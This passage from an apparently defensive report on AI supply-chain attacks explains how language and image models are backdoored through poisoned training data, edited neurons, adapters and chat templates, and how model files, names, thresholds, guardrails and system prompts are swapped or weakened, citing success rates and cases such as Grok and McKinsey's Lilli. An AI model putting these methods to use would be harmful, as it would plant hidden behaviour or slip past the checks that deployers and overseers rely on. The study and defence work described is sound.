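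Other work suggests that backdoors are easier to find than *Sleeper Agents* implied. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Microsoft researchers found that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them and can leak those examples, including the trigger. Partial or approximate versions of the trigger often also activate the backdoor. A scanner that uses these weaknesses needs access to the model file and works best when the backdoor always produces the same output.

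### BadBone, a backdoor that waits for the customer

In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, the customer's own training weakened the backdoor. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) designed a backdoor that needs the customer's changes to work. They customised image models with prompt learning, a method that needs little compute. It leaves the model unchanged and learns a fixed border of pixels to add to every picture, which steers the model towards the customer's own categories. The backdoor activates only when an image has both the learned border and the attacker's trigger.

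To build it, the attacker has to guess how the customer will customise the model. Yang and colleagues alternated between learning a border, as the customer later would, and training the model to misclassify marked images that had such a border. The customer then learned a new border from different images. In a test on ten everyday categories, including cars, cats and ships, two models put 98.66% and 98.92% of marked images in the category the attacker had chosen. Before any customisation, marked images went to that category 0.10% of the time, the same as with a clean model.

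A customer might even prefer the backdoored model. In that same test, it classified 91.04% of unmarked images correctly after customisation, compared with 51.58% for the clean model, because the attacker had trained it on similar pictures. Its accuracy on its original task was lower, at 72.03% instead of 76.15%, which a customer could have noticed by checking the published accuracy.

Yang and colleagues tried six published defences, with poor results, according to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*. Neural Cleanse and ABS rated all six poisoned models as clean. MNTD caught the largest models but missed most of the others. CLP suppressed the backdoor but left the model too damaged to use, and D-BR didn't remove it. A scan of the downloaded file examines a backdoor that isn't working yet, so a clean result is almost to be expected.

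The attacker needs some knowledge of the customer. When Yang and colleagues prepared the backdoor with a different collection of everyday photographs, 97.64% of marked images still went to the chosen category. With a collection of faces, the figure fell to 79.26%, and accuracy on the customer's task was 11.5%, about the same as guessing among ten categories. The attack also depends on the customer using prompt learning in the way the supplier recommends. Nobody has reported the attack outside the laboratory, and the experiments used image models, so it is unclear how well it would work on the bank's language model.

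### Swapping the whole file

The simplest replacement is a new file under the old name and version number. Banerjee notes that a swap like this bypasses every defence that protects the training data. The bank could have perfect labels and still run a model that somebody else trained on false ones. Anyone who can overwrite the validated model can usually copy it too, so an attacker can fine-tune the copy to add a backdoor and install it in the original's place. The copy's ordinary scores should stay much closer to the original's than those of a model trained from scratch would.

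Fine-tuning a backdoor into a model can be cheap. Digital Trends reported in 2026 that Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, had poisoned an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. After training on ten poisoned examples, the model reliably wrote code with a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on the victim's machine. The work cost under $100 and took about an hour. She found larger models easier to compromise. The report gives no success rate and doesn't compare the model's ordinary abilities before and after, so it is better evidence that an attacker needs little effort than that the altered model would pass a bank's tests.

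The cue can be a pattern in ordinary input rather than a strange word. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes models that repair security flaws correctly in any software project but add one extra, harmless line when the code belongs to the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The models recognise the kernel from file paths and coding style. The researcher also trained them not to add the line to other operating systems' code, so that only the Linux kernel would trigger it. At the bank, a substitute model could respond in the same way to a pattern of payments, which a search of the records for odd text would not find.

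A corrupted model can do more harm in a coding agent, because the agent can act on the model's output. In *Trained to betray*, a November study by Microsoft's security researchers, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. The agent's permissions limit how much harm that code can do.

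Downloaders can check for a swapped model file by comparing it with a published hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. Gu and colleagues looked at the Caffe Model Zoo, the most popular site for sharing models in 2017, and found that 22 of its 39 models had no hash. For one popular model, the hash didn't match the file. Gu and colleagues suspected that the model's author had updated the file and forgotten the hash. None of the 24 comments on the model's page mentioned the mismatch, so users evidently weren't checking.

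### Editing an approved file

An attacker can also leave the approved model in place and alter a small part of it. The French start-up Mithril Security gave an early demonstration, PoisonGPT, in July 2023. The company edited a single stored fact in GPT-J-6B, a language model from the research group EleutherAI. The edited model named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon and otherwise answered much as before. Its accuracy on a benchmark for toxic language differed from the original's by 0.1 percentage points. Mithril put the edited model on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, under an account name one letter short of EleutherAI's.

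PoisonGPT gave its false answer to anyone who asked the right question, without a secret cue. It passed benchmarks because they cover a tiny share of the questions a model can answer. The equivalent at the bank would be a model that is wrong about one fact, such as which documents prove a customer's identity.

Three years later, Microsoft researchers used a similar amount of editing to plant a command. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues rewrote a handful of dormant neurons, units inside a network that almost never activate. Each rewritten neuron stays inactive on ordinary text but, once the trigger has appeared, pushes the model to produce one particular word or fragment. The neurons take effect one after another until the model has written a whole command, which the agent then runs. A command of ten fragments needs about ten neurons. The researchers credit Claude Code,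 Anthropic's coding agent, with finding the central idea on its own in February 2026.

Zeng and colleagues changed seven of more than 12,000 neurons in a model with 8 billion parameters, using only 23 example tasks to fit the changes. The planted command appeared in 98.8% of test tasks with the trigger and in none without it. With about 2,400 examples, the rate with the trigger rose to 99.7%. The attack worked less well on a 27-billion-parameter model, with success rates of 51.0% from 23 examples and 83.7% from about 2,400, although Zeng and colleagues call this model and another larger one equally vulnerable.

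A fraud score is shorter than a command, usually just a few fragments. If the method also worked for fraud scores, fewer neurons might be enough to make the bank's model give marked payments a low score. Zeng and colleagues didn't test this.

The method undercuts part of Banerjee's argument that direct edits are a lesser threat. His crude examples, such as setting parameters to zero or adding random noise, cause a sudden drop in performance that a developer would see in its training records. The neuron edits barely changed the model's predictions on ordinary tasks, so performance records would show little. Comparing the running file with a saved original would still reveal the edits, as long as the attacker couldn't reach both.

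An attacker would need write access to the stored parameters, which could come from a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). Microsoft hasn't seen anyone use the technique in a real attack. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at Exabeam, agreed that backdoors deserve caution but thought the "sleeper agent" framing went further than the evidence supports. His criticism seems fair as a comment on how common the attack is, but rarity wouldn't make the edit any harder for an intruder who already has write access.

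### Taking over a name

Some systems fetch a model by name every time they need it, and someone else can take over that name. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described this weakness in 2025 as Model Namespace Reuse. On Hugging Face, a model's full name is its author's account name followed by the model's own name. If the author deletes the account, someone else may be able to register the same account name and upload a different model under the old full name. Any system that still requests the old name then downloads the new model.

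Moving a model to another account creates a similar problem. According to SC Media, Hugging Face normally redirects requests from the old name to the new one, but the redirect stops working if the old account is deleted and a stranger registers its name and uploads a model with the same name as the original. The service never goes down in between, so users have little reason to suspect anything.

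Unit 42 found such abandoned names in Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, cloud platforms from which companies deploy models, and in thousands of open-source projects. SecurityWeek described a demonstration on Vertex AI, which still listed a model as verified although its author's account no longer existed. The researchers registered the account name, uploaded their own model with hidden code, and had Vertex AI deploy it. That gave them access to the part of Google's infrastructure running the model.

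They planted ordinary malicious code, which takes over the machine as the model loads. A malware scanner might catch it. The same route could deliver a backdoored model with no malicious code in it, and the company would then be running the wrong model with no intrusion to investigate. If the bank's servers download the supplier's general-purpose model by name whenever they restart, the attacker would need only an abandoned name that the bank still uses, not an account at the bank or the supplier.

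### Adding a small adapter

Fine-tuning a large model is expensive, so many developers leave it unchanged and train an adapter, a small file of extra parameters loaded with the model to modify its behaviour. The most common type is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). People share adapters on public sites, as they do models, and an attacker who controls the pipeline could add one to an approved model without changing the approved file. *BadNets* predates this technique, which makes the attack smaller and easier to distribute.

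*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* describes an attack on a language model that screens incoming text for hidden instructions. Poisoning a small fraction of the training examples was enough to plant a backdoor at close to full strength, while the adapter kept its ordinary accuracy. The trigger was a citation of a particular internet standard. Citations of any other standard in that series also activated the backdoor, but similar-looking citations from other organisations did not. A defender would therefore need to guess the right series to find it. The bank's safety filter could have the same weakness and let through any harmful reply that mentions a certain kind of document.

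*Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* presents a way to backdoor an existing adapter without its original training data. The method is also designed to keep the backdoor from activating by accident, a weakness of earlier methods.

Defenders have begun to respond to the number of adapters in circulation. *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* tests a way to screen them without running the model, using 500 examples. *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models*, published by the security company CrowdStrike in November 2026, proposes a two-stage check before deployment.

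### Records that describe a different model

Each kind of replacement leaves a different part of the bank's records looking correct.

| Replacement | What the attacker needs | What still looks right |
|---|---|---|
| Whole file swapped | write access to the registry | the model's name and version number |
| Approved file edited | write access to the stored file | name, version, file size and nearly all the parameters |
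| Name taken over | an abandoned account name on a public site | the name and download address in the bank's settings |
| Adapter added | permission to add a file or change what loads | the whole approved model, including its hash |

In every case, the bank's test report, signed approval and list of known weaknesses still describe the validated model, so rereading them won't reveal the replacement. Repeating the tests on the running model may not reveal it either, because the attacker built the replacement to pass them.

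The mismatch can mislead an investigation. Suppose a customer disputes a payment that the running model scored at 0.05. An auditor who runs the payment through an archived copy of the validated model gets 0.92, and nothing in the bank's files explains the difference. An auditor who uses the copy in the registry gets 0.05 again and may decide that the validated model made an ordinary mistake. The bank would then add the case to the training data for the next version and leave the substitute in place.

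Routine monitoring is unlikely to catch a patient attacker. The validated model catches about 40 of the day's 50 frauds. If the attacker puts the trigger on one fraud a day, the average falls to just over 39. Even with nothing wrong, the daily count would typically vary by about three in either direction.

A backdoor in the substituted model can also survive that model's replacement. If the bank builds its next model by fine-tuning the file in the registry, it starts from the attacker's version. Zhan and colleagues' results suggest that fine-tuning would weaken a backdoor but might not remove it. The new model would go through its own genuine approval, so an investigator who later compared it with the registry's approved version would find that they match exactly.

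### When the provider changes the model

Many companies send text to a provider's servers instead of holding a model file themselves, and the provider decides which model replies. The provider can replace that model with a newer one, or with a smaller or compressed one that costs less to run. The customer's contract may allow this, so it may not be an attack, but the customer's validation no longer applies. A dishonest employee or an intruder at the provider could also substitute a backdoored model.

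The customer usually has no direct way to tell whether the model has been replaced. Vaughan (2026) points out that OpenAI's coding tool Codex CLI accepts whatever model the chosen provider serves. It can't check the model against a known hash or detect a change of model between sessions. It also keeps no record of which version produced which output, so a company that later found a flaw in one version could not work out which of its code that version had written.

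There is some evidence that providers serve different models from the ones customers expect. In 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin's *Model Equality Testing* compared the output of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with output from the files Meta released. The output of 11 services differed measurably. Compression or different software settings could account for the differences, so they don't show bad intent.

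Even a well-meant model update can disrupt a system built around a score. The bank chose its threshold of 0.80 from the validated model's scores. If the provider's new version scores the same payments 0.05 lower, every payment that used to score between 0.80 and 0.85 now goes through at the same threshold.

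## Altered fraud and safety thresholds, from 2018

An attacker who raises the bank's threshold lets more fraud through without changing the scores. A provider's update that lowers the scores can have the same effect. Anyone who can edit the stored threshold can change which payments go through, and checking the model, the training data or the labels would not reveal the change.

### Why a worse threshold can look better

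Suppose a larger bank screens 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. The table gives illustrative results for three thresholds.

| Threshold | Frauds caught | Frauds missed | Honest payments flagged | Share of alerts that are correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 980 | 20 | 50,000 | 1.9% | 95.00% |
| 0.80 | 900 | 100 | 5,000 | 15.3% | 99.49% |
| 0.97 | 400 | 600 | 500 | 44.4% | 99.89% |

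Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.97 multiplies missed frauds by six, but almost all the figures that staff see each day improve. Alerts fall from 5,900 to 900, and the share that are correct nearly triples. Accuracy also rises, because the change removes 4,500 false alarms and adds 500 missed frauds. The bank learns about those frauds only when customers report them, perhaps weeks later.

Let F be the number of frauds that score above the threshold and H the number of honest payments that do. The bank catches F of the 1,000 frauds, and F/(F + H) of its alerts are correct. Raising the threshold cannot increase F, but it increases the share of correct alerts whenever H falls by a larger proportion than F, as it does here, where H falls by 90% and F by 56%.

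Raising a fraud threshold can be the right choice. The move from 0.80 to 0.97 lets through 5,000 more payments, 500 of them fraudulent, so it saves the bank money if a missed fraud costs less than nine false alarms. If the average fraud costs $500 and a false alarm costs $10 in staff time, the change loses $250,000 and saves $45,000. If the bank puts a false alarm at $60, because annoyed customers leave, the change saves $270,000 against the same loss and looks sensible. A corrupt insider could argue openly for the higher threshold, or change it secretly and, if anyone noticed, claim to have been cutting false alarms.

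If the software blocks payments automatically, lowering the threshold to 0.20 stops 80 more frauds but refuses 45,000 more honest payments. If investigators check each alert first, they face 50,980 alerts instead of 5,900. A team with time to check 6,000 in order of arrival would find about 115 frauds, down from 900. The team could avoid most of this loss by starting with the highest scores, because it would then reach the original 5,900 alerts before the new ones.

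A small change to a threshold can have a large effect when many scores sit close to it. *One Word Opens the Gate* (2026) tested models that decide whether an AI agent's action may go ahead. On one task, lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.40 raised the share of legitimate requests blocked from 26.0% to 70.7%, with no attack under way.

A thief would probably want a narrower change than any of these. If the bank sets separate thresholds for different kinds of payment, raising only the threshold for transfers to a particular country would hardly affect the bank's totals. Relabelling past frauds can open a similar gap, but only after the next retraining, whereas a new threshold applies to the next payment.

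No public report up to December 2026 describes an attacker secretly changing a fraud or safety threshold. Such attacks may be rare, or victims may mistake the changes for business decisions. However, two organisations have changed their own thresholds, and the results are public.

### U.S. Bank's limits on money-laundering alerts

Banks use software to flag transactions that might be money laundering. Investigators review these alerts and report suspicious activity to the government. In February 2018, US prosecutors charged the owner of U.S. Bank, then the country's fifth-largest bank, with failures in this work between 2009 and 2014. The company admitted its conduct and agreed to pay $528 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*. In return, prosecutors deferred the charges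 for two years.

The bank had limited the number of alerts to what its staff could handle instead of setting thresholds by risk, according to the *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes agency. The software used 22 rules to look for suspicious activity, and the bank capped the six that produced the most alerts. Such a cap acts as a threshold that rises whenever suspicious activity does. If a rule is capped at 1,000 alerts a month and the number of suspicious transactions doubles from 1,000 to 2,000, half of them go unchecked while the monthly alert count stays the same.

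After an account set off an alert, the bank also blocked all further alerts on it for 90 days. A 2013 review of three sample rules found that this had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating.

Staff investigated samples of transactions that fell just outside the limits and regularly found that the bank should have reported more than 25% of them, and sometimes as many as 80%. Employees asked for lower thresholds and more investigators. The bank stopped this testing in April 2012 and kept the caps. That year it had about 30 investigators and more than $340 billion in assets.

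The same test would expose the raised threshold in the earlier example. Of the 5,000 payments that score between 0.80 and 0.97, 500 are frauds, so a random sample of 100 of those payments would contain about ten frauds.

When U.S. Bank later re-examined six months of transactions without the old limits, it generated 24,179 more alerts and filed 2,121 more reports, about one for every eleven alerts. FinCEN says the late reports covered more than $700 million in transactions, but this total includes reports caused by other failings, such as poor checks on high-risk customers. FinCEN attributes 1,528 reports, covering $318 million, to suppressed alerts.

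The people responsible hid the caps from the bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. The chief compliance officer also removed references to the caps from a presentation for the chief executive. The regulator had been asking since 2008 for an independent check of the monitoring software, but the bank let the employee who managed the software prepare the validation.

The officials who kept the caps were in charge of the programme, so this was not an intrusion, and the software applied rules instead of a language model. An outside attacker could raise a threshold but couldn't order staff to stop testing below it. On the other hand, U.S. Bank's limits lasted five years even though several employees knew about them and objected, and nobody would object to a change they hadn't noticed.

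### Meta's higher bar for removing posts

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta's content filters would "require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, 2025). He accepted that Facebook and Instagram would miss more harmful material in exchange for removing fewer innocent posts. Meta had estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 might have been mistakes.

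According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company raised the thresholds of its automated systems, sometimes required several layers of review before a removal, and switched off systems that made too many mistakes. Mistakes in the US halved by the end of March. By the summer they had fallen by more than 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

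Meta also publishes prevalence, an estimate of how much of what people view breaks its rules. The figures for violent and graphic content on Facebook changed as follows.

| Period | Prevalence | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| Early 2025 | about 0.09% | more sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Spring 2025 | rose further | changes made to reduce mistakes |
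| Summer 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | mostly changes in how reviewers label samples |
| Late 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | adjustments to detection technology |
| Spring 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | real-world events |

Prevalence roughly tripled in 18 months, but Meta attributed only part of the rise to its effort to make fewer mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes that summer's increase mainly to new reviewer training, so the earlier and later figures may not be comparable. The fall in late 2025 is better evidence that filter settings matter, because Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes it to changes in detection. The same report describes a bug that briefly more than doubled the number of wrongly removed posts, an effect similar to that of lowering a threshold.

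The figures could also understate the harm. Meta loosened some of its rules at the same time, so posts that used to count as violations no longer do. The digital rights group SMEX argues that even a small rise in prevalence may therefore hide a larger rise in harmful posts.

Meanwhile, an average of around 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct at the end of June 2026, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Someone who watched only those high figures would have missed the rise in violent content, just as the bank's alert team would miss the extra fraud. Meta could detect the rise because reviewers also check samples of what people view. A bank could similarly investigate a random sample of the payments it let through, but the sample would need to be large. In the example, 10,000 such payments would contain about one fraud at the old threshold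 and six at the new one.

### Weakening a safety filter

Companies that run language models on Amazon's Bedrock service can add guardrails, which filter what users type and what the model replies. According to the security company Trend Micro, the filters classify content by the confidence that it is harmful, from none to high, in categories such as hate and violence. The customer sets a filter strength for each category, which works as a coarse threshold because a low strength lets more borderline content through. An attacker who has only the permission to update guardrails can weaken them all.

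In June 2026 the software company Elastic published *AWS Bedrock Guardrail Deleted or Weakened*, a rule for detecting such changes. It compares them to disabling a security tool and tells staff to check each one against the organisation's approved changes. Defenders evidently consider the attack plausible, but the rule doesn't show that anyone has carried it out.

A weakened safety filter may go unnoticed for longer than a weakened fraud threshold. People whose money disappears complain to the bank, but someone who asked for a harmful reply and got it has no reason to complain. An attacker who made the filter too strict would draw complaints almost at once.

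### Changing the standing instructions

An attacker could also edit the system prompt. In *System Prompt Poisoning*, Guo and Cai (2025) added instructions that told models to shift their answers in one direction, for example by giving every input a lower score. This worked on all five models and every task they tested, including rating the mood of sentences, detecting spam and finding flaws in code. They graded the attacks as highly, partly or not effective but gave no success rates, so it is unclear how precisely an attacker could control a score. At the bank, a prompt that lowered every fraud score would have the same effect as a higher threshold.

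They also tried putting wrongly scored examples into the prompt. The examples mostly affected inputs that resembled them, which would suit an attacker who wanted to protect one kind of payment.

Unauthorised prompt changes have happened in practice. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began answering unrelated questions on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the company's explanation that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said the change had bypassed its usual review, and promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.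 It didn't name the person or explain how they had avoided the review.

It was the second such incident in three months. In February, Grok had briefly censored sources that mentioned Musk and President Trump spreading misinformation, and an xAI co-founder blamed an employee for making an unapproved prompt change (Engadget, *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, 2025). In July, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), from Senator Hickenlooper's office, asked which of the promised checks the company had introduced.

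Nearly everything known about the cause of the May incident comes from xAI. Users noticed the change quickly because Grok brought up the subject in unrelated conversations. An edit that changed only its answers about, say, one company's products might have lasted much longer.

An outsider nearly had the same power over Lilli, the internal AI assistant of the consulting firm McKinsey. *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, by the security start-up CodeWall, describes how the company's AI agent found a flaw on February 28, 2026 and gained read and write access to Lilli's database within two hours. The database held the system prompts, so an attacker could have rewritten the assistant's instructions, including what it refused to do, without releasing new software. CodeWall says it changed nothing.

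CodeWall sells this kind of testing, so it has an interest in making the danger sound serious. McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms the vulnerability and says the firm fixed it within hours. It says an investigation found no evidence that anyone had accessed client data, but doesn't mention prompts. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* therefore records the write access as CodeWall's allegation. CodeWall adds that a rewritten prompt leaves no trace in the logs, but that depends on whether the company records changes to its database.

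### Changing the code around the model

Ordinary software passes each payment to the model and then passes the score on to be compared with the threshold, and an attacker can tamper with either step. A line of code that subtracts 0.17 from every score has the same effect as raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.97, because only scores above 0.97 would still exceed 0.80. Anyone who checked the threshold setting would still find 0.80.

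Grok's next failure came from an accidental problem in code of this kind. On July 7, 2025, an update to software upstream of the chatbot brought back a set of old instructions, and Grok posted antisemitic messages, including praise for Hitler. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). In a statement quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model". Testing the model alone would therefore not have caught the problem.

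An attacker could also alter the input on its way to the model. In *Targeted Manipulation*, Luszczynski (2025) made small changes to share prices before they reached a forecasting model, which could double the slope of the predicted trend. A detector meant to tell altered prices from real ones was right only 57% of the time. The paper also proposes sample malware that would make these changes inside the software library that runs the model, leaving the approved model itself unchanged. The work is a laboratory demonstration, and an attacker would first have to get the malware onto the victim's machine.

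Language models come with a small program, the chat template, that arranges the system prompt and the user's messages into the format the model expects. It runs every time someone uses the model. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added fewer than ten lines to the templates of 18 models. When a chosen phrase appeared in a user's message, the altered template inserted a hidden instruction to give plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. Without the phrase, the template's output was identical to the original's.

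The altered files passed the automated security scans on Hugging Face. In another test, a shopping agent that used an altered template sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server in all four trials and then completed the purchase as normal. The attack was less reliable on a standard set of agent tasks, where its success rate ranged from 19% to 69% across three models.

Those files contain both the template and the parameters, so a bank that had kept the original hash could detect the edit by hashing the whole file. Many users have no original to compare with, because they download compressed copies made by volunteers. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack on a template stored with the tokenizer. The model classifies ordinary inputs correctly but gives the attacker's chosen answer to marked ones. A bank that hashed only the parameter file would miss this attack, because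 the hash would still match the approved model's.

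## Poisoned training data for language models, from 2023

A matching hash shows only that a model file has not changed since the bank approved it. If the supplier trained the model on corrupt data, the approved file already contains the behaviour the attacker planted, and the hash check will not detect it. Most pretraining data comes from the public web, where anyone can publish.

In 2025 a large experiment found that a few hundred poisoned documents could be enough to plant a simple backdoor in a language model, whatever the model's size. Researchers had long assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which made larger models look safer because developers train them on more text. The 520-billion-parameter model in NIST's estimate needs about 11 trillion tokens, so poisoning 0.1% of its data would take 11 billion tokens, or some 80,000 novels' worth of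 text.

### How outsiders reach the training data

Carlini and colleagues argued in 2023 that strangers could realistically change datasets as large as language models need. Besides buying lapsed domains, an attacker could exploit the copies of Wikipedia that developers download. Someone who edits an article shortly before the next copy is made can get false text into it, even if volunteers reverse the edit minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, an open dataset for pretraining.

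In 2024 Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data for models with up to 7 billion parameters, then trained the models further to follow instructions and prefer safe replies. A backdoor that produced gibberish survived the later training, but one meant to unlock harmful replies mostly did not. They trained every model on the same number of tokens, so they could not tell whether a larger model with a larger dataset would need more poisoned data.

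### 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for efficient training, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each of these eight set-ups, they put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data, and they ran every combination three times.

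Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to train a model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. This behaviour is easy to measure during pretraining, before a model has learned to answer questions.

Souly and colleagues measured the attack's effect by perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is to a language model. A perplexity of 50 means that the average token is as hard to guess as a pick from 50 equally likely options. The researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text noticeably broke down.

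The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at all four model sizes with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, a tiny share of the training data.

| Parameters | Training data | Share made up by 250 poisoned documents | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
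| 2 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.0011% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion tokens | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

A likely reason is that no clean data conflicts with the attacker's examples. When a corrupt investigator relabels fraud in one segment of the bank's records, the genuine records in that segment counteract the false labels, so the attacker has to falsify one in nine records there. A segment defined by an invented trigger contains only the attacker's examples, however much clean data there is elsewhere. Kearns and Li's percentages still apply to an attacker who wants to raise the error rate on ordinary inputs.

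A trigger that makes a model output gibberish could be enough to steal money. If the system allows a payment when the model's answer is unreadable, as the default in *SR-Fraud* does, a thief would only have to put the trigger in the payment details.

Souly and colleagues then tested poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its original run, and planted a backdoor that switched its language from English to German. At every rate, the backdoor's success depended on how many poisoned samples the model had been trained on. The model needed more of them when many were in the same batch, the group of examples it processes together. The researchers suspect that training has to adjust a model a certain number of separate times before it learns the behaviour.

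### How far clean training removes the poison

The German backdoor faded slowly when Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data. They had planted it using three different mixtures of clean and poisoned data. With each mixture, the backdoor's success rate reached almost 100%, then fell over at least 1,700 further steps, at a speed that differed between mixtures. The researchers chose not to draw a general rule from three cases.

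Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked much better. Souly and colleagues imitated safety training by showing the models German questions with English answers. This brought the attack success rate close to zero in Pythia. They had also fine-tuned the same backdoor into OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, where about 100 such examples cut the rate to below 30%. But developers can only train against behaviour they have thought of, and few would think to train a model not to answer in German.

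Souly and colleagues showed that 250 documents can plant a backdoor in a language model. They didn't put their 72 models through realistic later training, so they didn't show that the backdoor would still work when customers use the model.

Poisoning during fine-tuning followed the same pattern as in pretraining. Researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the German backdoor needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to exceed an 80% success rate at every dataset size.

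However, the number of poisoned examples needed depends on other settings. In one test with 1,000 examples, a sixteenfold increase in the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model, reduced the number needed to pass 80% success from 90 to 20. A count from one laboratory is therefore a rough guide to what another training run would need.

### Backdoors that run commands

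In October 2026 researchers from Anthropic and its fellowship programme took poisoned models through the later training stages that Souly and colleagues had left out. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* describes three models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, pretrained on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. The team then trained them on clean data, first to imitate good answers, then to prefer safe replies, and finally to complete command-line tasks whose results a program could check. Each model became an agent that carries out requests by writing commands for a computer to run.

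The planted behaviour was a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can change that program at any time, so the same backdoor could steal files one month and delete them the next.

The team tried two kinds of trigger. One was a string of characters that rarely occurs in ordinary text, so the attacker must plant it somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name. The company's employees would type such paths in their normal work, so the attacker would not have to do anything to activate the backdoor. Paths of this kind that were not in the poisoned data activated it about as often as those that were.

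An agent gets 32 attempts at each test request, and the main measure counts the request as a success if at least one attempt contains the planted command. The table shows results after all the clean training, averaged over three runs.

| Parameters | Company name, 32 attempts | Company name, single attempt | Rare string, 32 attempts | Rare string, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
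| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The 32-attempt figure suits an attacker who needs to break into a company only once and whose trigger appears in many employees' requests, while the single-attempt figure is a better guide for a thief who needs one particular payment to go through. The averages also include runs with very different results. For the middle-sized model with the company-name trigger, the three runs ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

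Repeated attempts helped less than they would if every request were equally vulnerable. With a 1.8% chance each time, at least one of 32 independent attempts would succeed about 44% of the time, but the actual figure for the rare string was 10.5%. The successes were evidently concentrated in a minority of requests.

The form of the poisoned documents made a large difference. Some were imitation conversations in which an assistant replied to the trigger with the command. Others were ordinary documents, such as forum answers and notes on software changes, stating as fact that the trigger calls for the command. At 4 billion parameters, with the company-name trigger, the statements gave 92.7% and the imitation conversations 3.2%. The researchers suggest that later training on clean conversations overwrites a learned way of replying but not a learned false fact. Ordinary prose is also harder to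 filter out of a web dataset than odd transcripts.

### Comparing the amounts

The 0.1% rate amounts to about 240 times as many tokens as the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used, and it seems like a return to fixed percentages. The later team also tested much smaller amounts of poisoned data.

| Poison | Share of the corpus | Planted behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 420,000 tokens (250 documents) | 0.00016% to 0.0035% | gibberish, measured at the end of pretraining | worked at every size up to 13 billion parameters |
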